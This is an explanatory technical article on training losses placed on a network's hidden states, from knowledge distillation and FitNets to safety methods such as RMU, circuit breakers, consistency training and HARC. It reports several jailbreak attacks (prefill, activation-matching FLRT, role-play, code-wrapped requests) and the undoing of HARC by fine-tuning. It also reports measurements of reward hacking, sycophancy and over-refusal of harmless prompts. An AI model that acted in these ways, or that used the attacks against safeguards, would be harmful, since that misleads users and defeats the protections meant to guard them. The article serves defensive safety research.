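# Supervising intermediate layers: what hint losses, attention transfer and deep supervision imply for hidden-state safety training

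## Losses on outputs and losses on hidden states

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's behaviour on an example is from what the trainer wants. For most networks, including language models, the loss depends only on the final output, such as the predicted label of an image or the predicted next word of a text. But a network also computes many intermediate values before its output, and a trainer can put a loss on those as well. Researchers in image recognition began using such losses around 2014, mostly to get small networks to perform like large ones. Since about 2024, AI safety researchers have applied the same kind of loss to language models, to make them refuse harmful requests under attack or to stop them from echoing a user's mistaken opinion.

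### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin".

The text first becomes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each word here is one token and the colon another, there are ten. The network looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called its embedding. Then come the layers. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out, each layer makes two additions to the vector at every position:

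x_mid = x_in + Attention(vectors at this and earlier positions)

x_out = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The attention block moves information between positions. For example, at "is" it can fetch what earlier layers computed at "Dallas". The MLP, a small feed-forward network, then works on each position separately. The resulting vector at one layer and one position is called a hidden state, or activation. Each block adds its result to a running vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with a classical feed-forward network, where each layer replaces the previous representation. Because a transformer layer only adds to the residual stream, whatever an early layer writes stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it.

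After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Only the final position attends to the entire prompt, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes. The model in that paper has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, so a ten-token prompt produces 32 × 10 × 4,096, or about 1.3 million, activations at the layer outputs alone. A loss on the next token depends on these activations only through their effect on a single prediction.

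In the Dallas case, the hidden states contain something worth supervising. Lindsey and colleagues found a group of internal features that stood for Texas, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they suppressed these features and switched on the ones for California, the model's output became "Sacramento". Their tracing method works through a simplified replacement of the model and gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In this example, it also found a shortcut that runs alongside the two-step route. But they made the swap in the original model, so at least here, a hidden state carries a fact that the output never mentions, and changing that fact changes the answer.

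### The loss and its gradient

The standard output loss for a language model is cross-entropy, which for one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token. If "Austin" is correct and gets probability 0.60, the loss is 0.51; at 0.90 it is 0.11. Backpropagation applies the chain rule backwards from the loss, layer by layer, to compute the gradient, which describes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. Each weight then moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Pre-training repeats this over a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues from the pre-trained weights on a much smaller set of examples, such as harmful requests paired with refusals. It can change all the weights, or it can use LoRA, a variant that needs less compute and memory because it freezes the weights and trains small low-rank additions to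 them.

A hidden-state loss enters the same procedure partway up the stack. If it sits at layer 16 of 32, its gradient runs down through layers 16 to 1, and layers 17 to 32 get no signal from it at all. In general form, training with such a loss minimises

L = L_output + λ · Σ_ℓ d(g_ℓ(h_ℓ), t_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the hidden state at layer ℓ, t_ℓ is a target for it, g_ℓ is a map that brings the hidden state into the target's space, d is a distance and λ is a weight. The sum runs over whichever layers the trainer picks, and usually over token positions too. Heo, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *A Comprehensive Overhaul of Feature Distillation*, wrote down nearly this formula for image networks, except that in theirs the target also passes through a transform of its own.

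The formula leaves several choices open, including the target and the layer. The target may be another network's hidden state on the same input, or the same network's hidden state from before training or on a cleaner version of the prompt. It may also be a class label, in which case g is a small classifier and d is the cross-entropy. Some losses push activations away from a value instead. For example, Representation Rerouting, the "circuit breaker" loss of 2024, turns activations on harmful text away from their original direction. Researchers have applied losses to one middle layer, several layers, or all of them, and *Optimizing LLMs for Resource-Constrained Environments* (2025), a survey of compression methods, still lists the choice of layer as an open problem.

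A map g is useful for two reasons. Teacher and student vectors may differ in length, and even when they don't, their coordinates need not correspond. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, together with every matrix that acts on it, would not change the model's behaviour. Two separately trained networks may therefore hold the same information in different directions, and comparing their vectors number by number would be meaningless. A small trained map, the projector, can learn to convert one network's coordinates to the other's. A model that trains towards its own earlier activations starts in the same coordinates as its target, so safety losses of this type can omit the projector.

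The map can also summarize the activations, for example by recording where in an image they are large. The loss does not constrain whatever the summary discards. Heo and colleagues tabulated what six earlier methods discard, and FitNets, the oldest, is the only one listed as discarding nothing.

The choice of distance d is a judgement about which differences matter. Many image networks pass their activations through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the target value is −2. Student values of −5 and +1 are equally far from it, each with a squared distance of 9. But the ReLU turns both −5 and −2 into 0, while +1 stays 1. The distance that Heo and colleagues proposed therefore assigns a penalty of 0 to −5 and 9 to +1. Transformers have no ReLU on the residual stream, so this fix doesn't carry over to them, but they have the same underlying problem. A plain squared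 distance penalises differences that don't affect later layers as heavily as differences that do.

Combining the two losses also requires choosing their weights and timing. Activation distances and cross-entropies have quite different scales. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, gave their output loss a weight of 1 and their activation loss a weight of 0.0001, because even small gradients from activations could change the model's behaviour a great deal. The weight can also vary during training. Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014), in *FitNets*, first trained the student up to a middle layer on the hidden-state loss alone, then trained the whole student on outputs alone.

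### Knowledge distillation on outputs

Most research on hidden-state losses grew out of knowledge distillation, which originally used a loss only on outputs. A small network, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of a large one, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, argued that the probabilities a teacher gives to wrong answers contain information that the correct label lacks. For example, a teacher may give a picture of a BMW a small probability of being a garbage truck, but a much smaller one of being a carrot.

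The difficulty is that such probabilities are often tiny and so barely affect the loss. The remedy is to divide the logits v by a temperature T before the softmax:

p_i = exp(v_i / T) / Σ_j exp(v_j / T)

With T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax, and a higher T gives a flatter, "softer" distribution. In the following invented example with three classes, the student picks the right class but ranks the two wrong ones in the wrong order.

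| | Car | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's logits | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Teacher's probabilities, T = 1 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| Teacher's probabilities, T = 4 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Student's logits | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Student's probabilities, T = 1 | 0.982 | 0.0003 | 0.018 |
| Student's probabilities, T = 4 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 |

This student's loss against the true label is 0.018, the same as the teacher's, and training on that loss lowers both wrong logits slightly. Its cross-entropy against the teacher's soft probabilities at T = 4 is 0.987, while a perfect match would give 0.832. The gradient of this second loss with respect to the logit of class i is (q_i − p_i)/T, where q is the student's probabilities. It is −0.039 for the truck, +0.039 for the carrot and zero for the car. Training on the soft probabilities therefore raises the truck logit and lowers the carrot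 logit, a correction that the label could not provide.

In practice Hinton and colleagues combined both signals:

L_output = α · H(y, q at T = 1) + (1 − α) · T² · H(p at T, q at T)

H is the cross-entropy and y is the true label. The factor T² compensates for the soft gradients shrinking as the temperature rises. A low α generally worked best. At very high temperatures, the gradient becomes proportional to the difference between the student's logits and the teacher's, if both sets of logits have a mean of zero. Output distillation then amounts to minimizing the squared distance between two vectors, which is also the form of the simplest hidden-state loss.

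Their first test used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. A large network made 67 errors, and a smaller "student" network trained only on the labels made 146. The student made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft probabilities at T = 20. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they adjusted a single number, the student's bias against 3s, it classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly. An output loss can evidently transfer a good deal about inputs missing from the training set, and a hidden-state loss has to improve on that to be worth using.

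However, the loss rewards agreement with the teacher only on inputs from the training distribution, so the student may not agree elsewhere. Papamakarios (2015) makes this limit explicit in *Distilling Model Knowledge* by writing the training objective as an average over a "data generator", a distribution that supplies the inputs.

For a language model, the classes are the tokens of the vocabulary, and each next-token prediction is one classification. According to *ALRA* (2026), distillation remains a common way to compress such models. The paper lists earlier students, including TinyBERT and MiniLM, that also learned from a teacher's hidden states or attention.

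*A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (Mansourian, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2025) argues for using more than the teacher's outputs because final predictions contain no information about its intermediate layers. It adds that a student may struggle to learn from the predictions alone, especially if its architecture differs from the teacher's. Heo and colleagues also argue that the outputs of a very accurate teacher hardly differ from the true labels. A higher temperature recovers much of the difference, as the table shows, which weakens their argument. On MNIST, the soft outputs alone brought the student within seven errors of its teacher. The survey's argument concerns how hard a network is to train, and it is stronger for very deep students or badly matched teacher-student pairs.

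### Features as a measure and features as the thing trained

Papers on "feature losses" mix two quite different uses of hidden states. Johnson, Alahi and Fei-Fei (2016), in *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution*, trained networks that turn one image into another, such as a blurry picture into a sharp one. Comparing the result with the desired image pixel by pixel works badly: shift an image sideways by one pixel and it looks the same to a person, yet the pixel difference can be very large. So they fed both images into a second network, VGG-16, which already knew how to classify photographs, and compared its activations:

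loss = ‖φ_j(ŷ) − φ_j(y)‖² / (C · H · W)

Here ŷ is the generated image, y the target image, φ_j the activations at layer j of VGG-16, and C · H · W the number of those activations. Matching an early layer produces images that look indistinguishable from the target, while matching a later layer preserves content and layout but loses colour, texture and exact shape.

VGG-16 stays frozen throughout. The gradient passes through it and changes only the network that made the image, and the loss doesn't directly constrain that network's own hidden states. A perceptual loss is therefore an output loss that uses a better measure of how images differ. Irpan and colleagues describe a similar method for language models, published by Papadatos and Freedman in 2024. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on activations, reads a sycophancy score from a reward model, and that score lowers the reward.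 The activations come from the reward model, not from the model whose outputs are scored.

In the other use, the loss is computed on hidden states of the network being trained, so every training step alters what the loss measures. FitNets works this way, as do Representation Rerouting and the other safety losses on hidden states. A lower perceptual loss means that the output has moved closer to the target, as measured by the frozen network, whereas a lower loss on a network's own layer 16 means only that layer 16 has changed. A separate test is needed to find out how the output changed.

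### From accuracy to harmlessness

What researchers learned about such losses when aiming for accuracy or compression may not hold when the aim is honesty or harmlessness, because the settings differ. In compression, the student lacks an ability that its teacher has, and researchers test it on images much like the training images. In safety fine-tuning, a language model often serves as its own teacher. It already refuses the plain request, and the training is supposed to extend the refusal to disguised versions. Attackers then test the model with prompts they have picked because they work, so they control what Papamakarios calls the data generator.

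Experiments that train the same models with both kinds of loss are recent, and several are on consistency training. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) defines this as training a model to behave similarly across a set of related inputs. One version, BCT, uses a loss on output tokens, and another, ACT, uses a loss on residual-stream activations. Irpan and colleagues found that on Google's Gemma and Gemini models, the two worked about equally well against sycophancy (the tendency to agree with a user's wrong opinion), but BCT worked better against jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request).

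*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports on models with known faults. In a model prone to reward hacking, or gaming the measure of success, the fault shrank by 55.2% on average under ACT and by 48.5% under BCT. In a sycophantic model, sycophancy rose by 18.8% under ACT and by 10.0% under BCT, though with 20 measurements per condition the BCT increase could be due to chance.

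## How safety losses on hidden states are built

ACT, the activation loss in those experiments, belongs to a family of safety losses that dates from 2024. The losses in this family differ in their target, layer, map and distance, but none uses a trained projector. Below, h is an activation of the model being trained, and h⁰ is the activation at the same layer in a frozen copy from before training.

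### RMU and its random target

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) came out of research on removing knowledge from trained models, known as unlearning. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published 3,668 multiple-choice questions in *The WMDP Benchmark* as a proxy for measuring knowledge useful in biological, chemical and cyber attacks. They designed RMU to lower a model's score on the biology and cyber questions while preserving its other abilities.

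Training uses a forget set x_f, made of biology papers and hacking-related documents from GitHub, and a retain set x_r of Wikipedia text. Each has its own term in the loss:

L_forget = mean of ‖h(x_f) − c·u‖²

L_retain = mean of ‖h(x_r) − h⁰(x_r)‖²

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

The vector u is a random unit vector with no negative entries, which Li and colleagues draw once and keep fixed. The constant c sets the target's length, and α sets the weight of the retain loss. Both terms use the activations of a single layer ℓ. Training updates only the weights in layers ℓ−2, ℓ−1 and ℓ, which saves memory.

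In the paper's first version, Li and colleagues called the method CUT and used a target meant to represent ignorance. They ran the frozen model on "You are a novice at penetration testing" and on the same sentence with "an expert", subtracted the second activation from the first, and added c times the difference to h⁰(x_f). With this target, Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biosecurity questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3% (guessing would give 25%). Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The final version uses a random vector, which has no such meaning, but it also left general ability mostly intact. Zephyr-7B's score on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, fell by 0.23 points from 7.33.

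RMU is less precise on topics close to the forbidden ones. Accuracy on MMLU's virology and computer security questions dropped sharply, which Li and colleagues attributed to the retain set, because Wikipedia text doesn't indicate which parts of those fields to keep. They also suspected that changing three layers may obscure knowledge more than remove it. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that a single ordinary token from the forget set can make the model misbehave when it appears in a harmless question. This is plausibly because RMU pushes the hidden states of all hazardous text toward one point, regardless of the context around each token.

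### Representation Rerouting, line by line

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, applied the idea to jailbreaks. They argued that although attacks vary, the activations behind a harmful answer don't depend on the attack that elicited it. A loss on those activations should therefore work without examples of any particular attack. Their loss is called Representation Rerouting (RR), and its training algorithm has six lines:

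1. For each step t = 1, …, T:
2. Sample x_s from the circuit-breaker set and x_r from the retain set.
3. Set c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = α · t/2T.
4. L_s = ReLU(cos(h⁰(x_s), h(x_s)))
5. L_r = ‖h⁰(x_r) − h(x_r)‖
6. L = c_s · L_s + c_r · L_r

Line 1 is a short loop: Zou and colleagues trained for 150 steps, which took 20 minutes on one GPU.

In line 2, the circuit-breaker set consists of harmful requests and answers written by an uncensored language model. Llama-3 refuses most harmful requests when they are stated plainly, so its activations on them are partly those of a model about to refuse. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the request from some examples and kept only the harmful answer. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and, for Llama-3, examples of refusals. Leaving out those refusals lowered attack success from 2.5% to 0.6% but also made the model less capable.

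Line 3 computes the two coefficients, which sum to α. With α = 10, the value used for Llama-3, the weight on harmful text starts just below 10 and falls to 5, while the weight on harmless text rises from almost 0 to 5.

Line 4 is the rerouting loss, which is the ReLU of the cosine between the original activation and the trained one. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose the original activation is (3, 4). If training turns it to (4, −3), the cosine and the loss are both 0. If training turns it to (−3, −4), the cosine is −1, which the ReLU converts to 0, so turning past a right angle doesn't reduce the loss further. If training lengthens it to (6, 8), the cosine is still 1, because it depends only on direction. The loss applies at layers 10 and 20, on both user and assistant tokens.

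The retain loss in line 5 is an unsquared distance, unlike RMU's. Line 6 adds the two terms, and the gradient of the sum updates only the LoRA weights.

Zou and colleagues also tried three other losses in place of line 4. One was RMU's distance to a constant random vector. The other two, RandP and RandC, drew a new random unit vector at every step, with only positive entries in RandP and entries centred at zero in RandC. On Llama-3-8B, RMU and RandC did not converge. RandP converged, but average success over six attacks was 9.7%, compared with 2.5% for the cosine loss. Both had an MT-Bench score of 8.0. Zou and colleagues concluded that the cosine loss was the most stable of the four.

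Centring may matter because it affects whether the training steps cancel out. If the targets come equally from all directions, their average distance from an activation is the same wherever the activation points, so the steps cancel. Random positive vectors, however, point in similar directions. If their entries are uniform between 0 and 1, any two of them have a cosine of about 0.75 in a space with thousands of dimensions. RandP's targets change at every step, but they all lie in roughly the same direction, so the steps add up.

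RMU's failure looks more like a tuning problem. Zou and colleagues mention that its length constant needs extensive adjustment, and the RMU loss did converge on Mistral-7B. There it reduced average attack success to 2.8%, compared with 7.0% for the cosine loss, but its MT-Bench score was 7.1 instead of 7.5. The ablation supports the claims that the cosine loss is easier to use and that it preserves more capability on Mistral, but it doesn't show that RR protects better on every model.

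In the 2024 paper, RR lowered attack success on Llama-3-8B from 38.1% to 3.8%, averaged over plain requests and nine attacks. The MT-Bench score barely changed (8.05 to 8.00), but refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. The paper also reports results for a probe that was trained on the same data and stopped the model whenever it flagged a token. Over five of the test settings, average attack success was 32.6% for the original model, 6.8% with the probe and 3.1% with RR. The probe therefore achieved a large part of the reduction without changing the model, at least against attackers who were not trying to fool the probe.

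Later attacks were much more successful against RR. *Align in Depth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested RR as a rival to its own defence, using an attack called FLRT. FLRT optimises a prompt until the model's activations resemble those of a maliciously fine-tuned copy, so it too uses a hidden-state loss, and the attacker must be able to read the activations. It succeeded on 81% of requests with RR and 95% without it.

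### Matching the plain prompt

RR needs text that someone has labelled as harmful. Consistency training needs only pairs of prompts: a plain one, such as "What is 2 + 2? (A): 4 (B): 5", and a wrapped one that adds a remark that a maths expert usually answers (B). BCT records the model's answer to the plain prompt and trains the model to give it to the wrapped one. ACT compares the activations on the two prompts instead. Irpan and colleagues define it as

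L_ACT = mean over ℓ and t of ‖h(wrapped) − sg(h⁰(plain))‖²

where ℓ runs over all layers and t over token positions. The "stop-gradient" sg marks the target as a constant, so that training moves the wrapped activations to the plain ones and never the reverse.

The idea for ACT came from activation patching, in which a researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another. When Irpan and colleagues copied the plain prompt's activations into the run on the wrapped prompt, Gemma 2 2B avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying at layer 20 alone gave 65%, which is why they apply the loss at every layer. ACT is meant to train the model to produce the patched activations without patching.

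The two prompts differ in length, so the loss also requires a rule for pairing tokens. Training on all positions made the model diverge. Irpan and colleagues therefore apply the loss only to the longest ending that the prompts share, which in the example is the whole question, and not to the response. If a jailbreak adds its text at the end, the shared ending can shrink to a single end marker, but in practice ACT still reduced such jailbreaks.

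Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, kept this design and changed what the loss compares. Their MLP Consistency Training (MLPCT) reads the values inside each MLP block rather than the residual stream. For an input vector x, these are

m = SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

where SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The loss is a cosine distance:

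L_MLPCT = mean over ℓ and t of 1 − cos(m(wrapped), m⁰(plain))

The method freezes the MLP weights and applies LoRA only to the attention blocks. Training can lower this loss only by changing the attention outputs so that the unchanged MLPs respond to the wrapped prompt as they did to the plain one. Switching the LoRA weights off recovers the original model, so training needs no second copy to compute the targets.

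Attention Consistency Training (AttCT) compares the attention weights themselves. At each position, every attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens it can read from, which makes its weights a probability distribution A. The loss is

L_AttCT = mean over ℓ, heads and t of JSD(A⁰(plain), A(wrapped))

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far two distributions lie from their average. If a head divides its attention between two tokens as 0.8 and 0.2 on the plain prompt and as 0.5 and 0.5 on the wrapped one, the divergence is about 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 0.69. Unlike ACT, this loss constrains only each head's attention weights, so the value vectors they combine can still differ.

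In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. Gautam and colleagues found that BCT stopped these attacks completely, but that neither ACT nor their two new losses was usable against them. They describe the hidden-state losses as degenerate in this case. A likely reason is that a transformer's activations at each token depend only on that token and earlier ones. The prefill comes after the request, so the activations on the request are the same with and without it, and the losses have no difference to reduce.

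### Contrastive losses

Contrastive learning trains a network to place similar inputs close together and dissimilar ones far apart. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) points out that RR is already a loss of this type. DrLIM, a contrastive loss from 2006, uses a squared distance for similar pairs and max(0, m − d) for dissimilar ones, where the margin m is the distance at which the penalty reaches zero. With d = 1 − cos and m = 1, the term for dissimilar pairs becomes max(0, cos), which is line 4 of RR. The squared distance corresponds to the retain loss.

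In their view RR leaves two things undone. It doesn't separate harmful activations from harmless ones, and it doesn't gather the harmful ones in one place, where the model might give a uniform reply such as a refusal. Their triplet loss adds both. Let ĥ be the average of the new harmful activations in a batch:

L_harmful = max(0, d(h_s, ĥ) − d(h_s, h⁰_s) + m_s)

L_harmless = max(0, d(h_r, h⁰_r) − d(h_r, ĥ) + m_r)

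The subscripts s and r stand for harmful and harmless text, as in RR. If a harmful activation is 0.6 from the average and 0.9 from its original value, and the margin is 0.5, the loss is 0.6 − 0.9 + 0.5 = 0.2. The loss reaches zero once the activation is closer to the average than to its original value by at least the margin. A third term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, keeps the model's output probabilities on harmless text near the original ones, so the full objective includes an output loss.

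Simko and colleagues also changed how they collect harmful activations, because a model that refuses plain requests rarely produces the activations of one that complies. RR handles this by deleting the request. Simko and colleagues instead insert a small attack network at a random layer, train it to make the model produce harmful answers, and use the resulting activations. They report that, compared with earlier losses of this kind, their method reduced the success rate of attacks on the input embeddings from 29% to 5% on Llama-3-8B. The attack network and the triplet loss work together, so this improvement is a result for the whole method.

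Zhang and colleagues combined the two aims in a single vector. For each harmful request, a model writes a harmless version and answers it. Their method, DeepAlign, then feeds in the harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer and the rest of the safe answer, and applies this loss to the last layer:

L = −α · cos(h, h⁰_safe − h⁰_bad)

Here h⁰_safe comes from the harmless dialogue and h⁰_bad from the harmful one. The loss has one such term for the last tokens of the harmful beginning and another for the safe continuation. A similar cosine term penalizes changes to the activations on harmless dialogues.

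Because the target is the difference between the safe and harmful activations, the loss, taken literally, rewards removing whatever they have in common, including information the model may need. For example, if h⁰_safe is (3, 1) and h⁰_bad is (3, −1), the target is (0, 2). The safe activation itself has a cosine of only 0.32 with this target, while (0, 1), which lacks the shared component, has a cosine of 1. The retain term limits this effect on harmless text. The results suggest that the problem is tolerable, since the model's rating on ordinary instructions barely changed and FLRT succeeded on only 6% of requests.

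### HARC and losses on a few directions

All the losses so far constrain whole vectors or whole attention patterns. *HARC* (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling; Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) constrains only how far an activation points in certain directions. It finds these directions by subtracting the average activation over 300 harmless prompts from the average over 300 harmful ones. The difference gives a harmfulness direction at the last token of the instruction and a refusal direction at the template tokens that follow the instruction.

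The cosines of the activations with these directions are p_harm and p_ref. On harmful and harmless prompts respectively, the losses are

L_harmful = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

L_harmless = max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref)

The loss treats the directions as a pair because jailbreaks can affect one without the other. Role-play prompts such as "Do Anything Now", for example, leave the harmfulness signal in place but suppress refusal. With invented values of p_harm = 0.6, p_ref = 0.1 and m = 0.5, the harmfulness term is zero, and the remaining loss of 0.4 trains only the refusal signal. Similar terms apply to the model's response, averaged over its first 32 tokens, because some attacks hide the harm in the prompt but not in the answer.

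HARC adds two output losses, a cross-entropy on written refusals and a KL term on harmless answers. Its target directions stop fitting the model as training changes it, so every 200 steps Chua and colleagues measure them again and blend 30% of the new values into the old.

On Llama-3.1-8B, HARC cut the average success rate of four attacks from 43.0% to 9.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data with cross-entropy alone cut it to 15.7%, and the resulting model refused many more harmless prompts. But HARC also adds a KL term that this baseline lacks, so the difference isn't due to the hidden-state terms alone. The method depends on the model already detecting some harm in a request. CodeAttack, which hides a request inside a programming task, barely activates either direction, and its success rate fell only from 35% to 29%. Someone with access to the weights can also undo HARC by fine-tuning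 on about 160 harmful examples.

### Pulling and pushing

These losses differ most in whether they pull activations towards a target or push them away from one. ACT, MLPCT and AttCT each have a definite target, and the loss is lowest when the model reproduces it. The main term of RR pushes activations away from the original ones. It is zero for any activation at a right angle or more to the original, which is half the space, so it doesn't determine where the activation ends up. Zou and colleagues observed that activations often became much longer after training, although no term in the loss rewards that. Under attack, their model tended to start a harmful answer and then switch to meaningless text.

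A loss that pulls activations toward a target needs a good target. For a wrapped prompt, the target comes from the plain prompt, so the result can only be as good as the model's behaviour on the plain prompt. This may be part of why consistency training made a sycophantic model more sycophantic. A loss that pushes activations away from their original values doesn't need a target, which is useful for harmful answers because the right activation is hard to define, but it does need a stopping point. According to Simko and colleagues, RepBend, a 2025 successor of RR, replaces the cosine with an ordinary distance that can grow without limit, and this makes training hard to balance. In tests by Chua and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B trained with RepBend refused 88% of harmless prompts and Qwen-2.5-7B refused all of them, while the models trained with RR stayed close to the originals. Poor settings for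 these models could also explain that result.

RMU is easy to misclassify because it is meant to disrupt hidden states, but its loss pulls them towards an arbitrary point, given by a random vector. The choice of vector affects the model's behaviour. When *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced the random vector with one that represents truthfulness, two 7-billion-parameter models became more truthful and still unlearned the hazardous material.

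Most of the older losses pull hidden states towards a target, usually one set by a teacher. Evidence about them therefore applies most directly to ACT and its relatives, and to retain losses, which pull activations on harmless text towards their old values. The closest precedent for the pushing term in RR is contrastive learning, although contrastive learning separates a network's hidden states on different inputs, whereas RR separates a model's hidden states from its own earlier ones on the same input. The table lists only the main term of each loss, not the retain and output terms.

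| Loss | Source | Layers | Map | Target | Distance | Pull or push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Li and colleagues | One | None | Fixed random vector | Squared distance | Pull |
| RR | Zou and colleagues | 10 and 20 | None | Original activation on the same harmful text | ReLU of the cosine | Push |
| ACT | Irpan and colleagues | All | None | Original activation on the plain prompt | Squared distance | Pull |
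| MLPCT | Gautam and colleagues | All | None; reads values inside the MLP | Original MLP values on the plain prompt | 1 − cosine | Pull |
| AttCT | Gautam and colleagues | All | Attention weights of each head | Original weights on the plain prompt | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Pull |
| Triplet loss | Simko and colleagues | Chosen by the trainer | None | Average harmful activation (towards) and original activation (away) | Difference of two distances, with a margin | Both |
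| DeepAlign | Zhang and colleagues | Last | None | Safe minus harmful activation | Negative cosine | Both |
| HARC | Chua and colleagues | Two to four | Cosine with the harmfulness and refusal directions | At least m on harmful text, at most 0 on harmless text | Hinge (zero once the target is met) | Both |

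## Hint losses in knowledge distillation

The closest precedent for safety losses that pull hidden states towards a target is the hint loss of FitNets. Earlier researchers had distilled large networks into students of similar shape, or into shallower and wider ones. Romero and colleagues designed the hint loss to train a student that was thinner than its teacher, to save computation, but also deeper, because depth tends to improve accuracy. Thin, deep networks were hard to train at the time, and a teacher's soft outputs helped only up to a point.

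### The two training stages

FitNets are convolutional networks. Each layer produces a stack of grids called channels, and each channel records how strongly one small filter responds at each place in the image. The method starts from a trained teacher and a student with random weights:

1. Pick a layer of the teacher, the hint layer, and a layer of the student, the guided layer. Both lie near the middle of their networks.
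2. Attach a small trainable map, the regressor, to the guided layer. Later papers call it a projector.
3. In stage one, train the regressor and the student's layers up to the guided layer on the hint loss.
4. Discard the regressor and keep the trained layers.
5. In stage two, train the whole student on the true labels and the teacher's soft probabilities, as in ordinary output distillation.

The hint loss for an image x is

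L_hint = ½ ‖u(x) − r(v(x))‖²

where u(x) is the teacher's activations at the hint layer, v(x) is the student's activations at the guided layer, and r is the regressor. Stage two doesn't include this loss, so the guided layer can drift away from the teacher's activations as soon as stage two begins. Safety losses such as ACT or RMU's retain term, by contrast, stay active throughout training.

The regressor is a convolution because a fully connected one would need too many weights. Suppose the hint is an 8 × 8 grid with 192 channels and the guided layer is a 10 × 10 grid with 80 channels. Connecting every value in one to every value in the other takes 8·8·192·10·10·80 weights, or about 98 million. The largest student that Romero and colleagues trained had 2.5 million. A 3 × 3 convolution gives an output the same size as the hint with 3·3·192·80 weights, or about 138,000.

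Romero and colleagues describe hints as a form of regularization, a constraint that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. They chose a guided layer in the middle because one near the top would leave the student too little freedom. In stage two, they gradually lowered the weight on the teacher's soft probabilities from 4 to 1. Images on which the teacher is confident influence that part of the loss most, so the student learns mostly from easy images at first.

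### The experiments of 2014

In Romero and colleagues' MNIST experiment, the student was twice as deep as the teacher but had only about 30,000 weights, compared with about 361,000 for the teacher. Trained on labels alone, the student misclassified 1.9% of the test digits. Output distillation lowered the error to 0.65%, and training with hints first lowered it to 0.51%, slightly better than the teacher's 0.55%. On the 10,000 test images, output distillation therefore removed 125 errors and the hints removed another 14, few enough that chance could explain them.

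Hints helped smaller students more. In a test of telling faces from other image patches, hints reduced error from 4.58% with output distillation to 2.55% for a student that needed 15 times fewer multiplications than its teacher, but only from 1.95% to 1.85% for one that needed 2.5 times fewer. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a 19-layer student trained with hints was more accurate than its five-layer teacher (91.61% against 90.18%) with less than a third of the weights.

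In the most informative experiment, Romero and colleagues made networks deeper but thinner, keeping the computation at about 30 million multiplications per image. Ordinary training on labels worked for networks of up to 5 layers, and output distillation for up to 7. According to the paper's text, training with hints worked for up to 13 layers, but the deepest architecture listed for this experiment has 11. At 107 million multiplications per image, hints also raised the test accuracy of a seven-layer network from 89.45% to 90.1%, even though it could be trained without them.

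### A better start or stronger regularization

Romero and colleagues offered two explanations. One is that hints give the student a better starting point. Output distillation started from random weights, while stage two of hint training started from the weights learned in stage one. That was the only difference, so if a network learns from one starting point and fails from the other, the starting point must be responsible.

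The other explanation is that hints regularize more strongly than output distillation does. The evidence is that networks that could be trained either way were more accurate when trained with hints. This evidence is weaker, because a better starting point could also raise test accuracy by helping the network fit the training images. Separating the two explanations would require comparing accuracy on the training images, but Romero and colleagues report only test accuracy for these networks.

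They also tried class labels instead of teacher activations as the target for the middle layer of the 19-layer student. When they trained this "supervised hint" jointly with the final output, the network failed to learn, whatever starting weights and learning rates they tried. Adding the teacher's soft probabilities as a target at the output didn't help. With label losses at every layer, as in deep supervision, the network did learn, but it was less accurate than with hints. They suggest that labels are too demanding a target for a middle layer. A layer that must already separate the classes may discard information that later layers need. These joint experiments all used labels at the middle layer, so their poor results aren't evidence against adding a teacher-based hint loss to an output loss.

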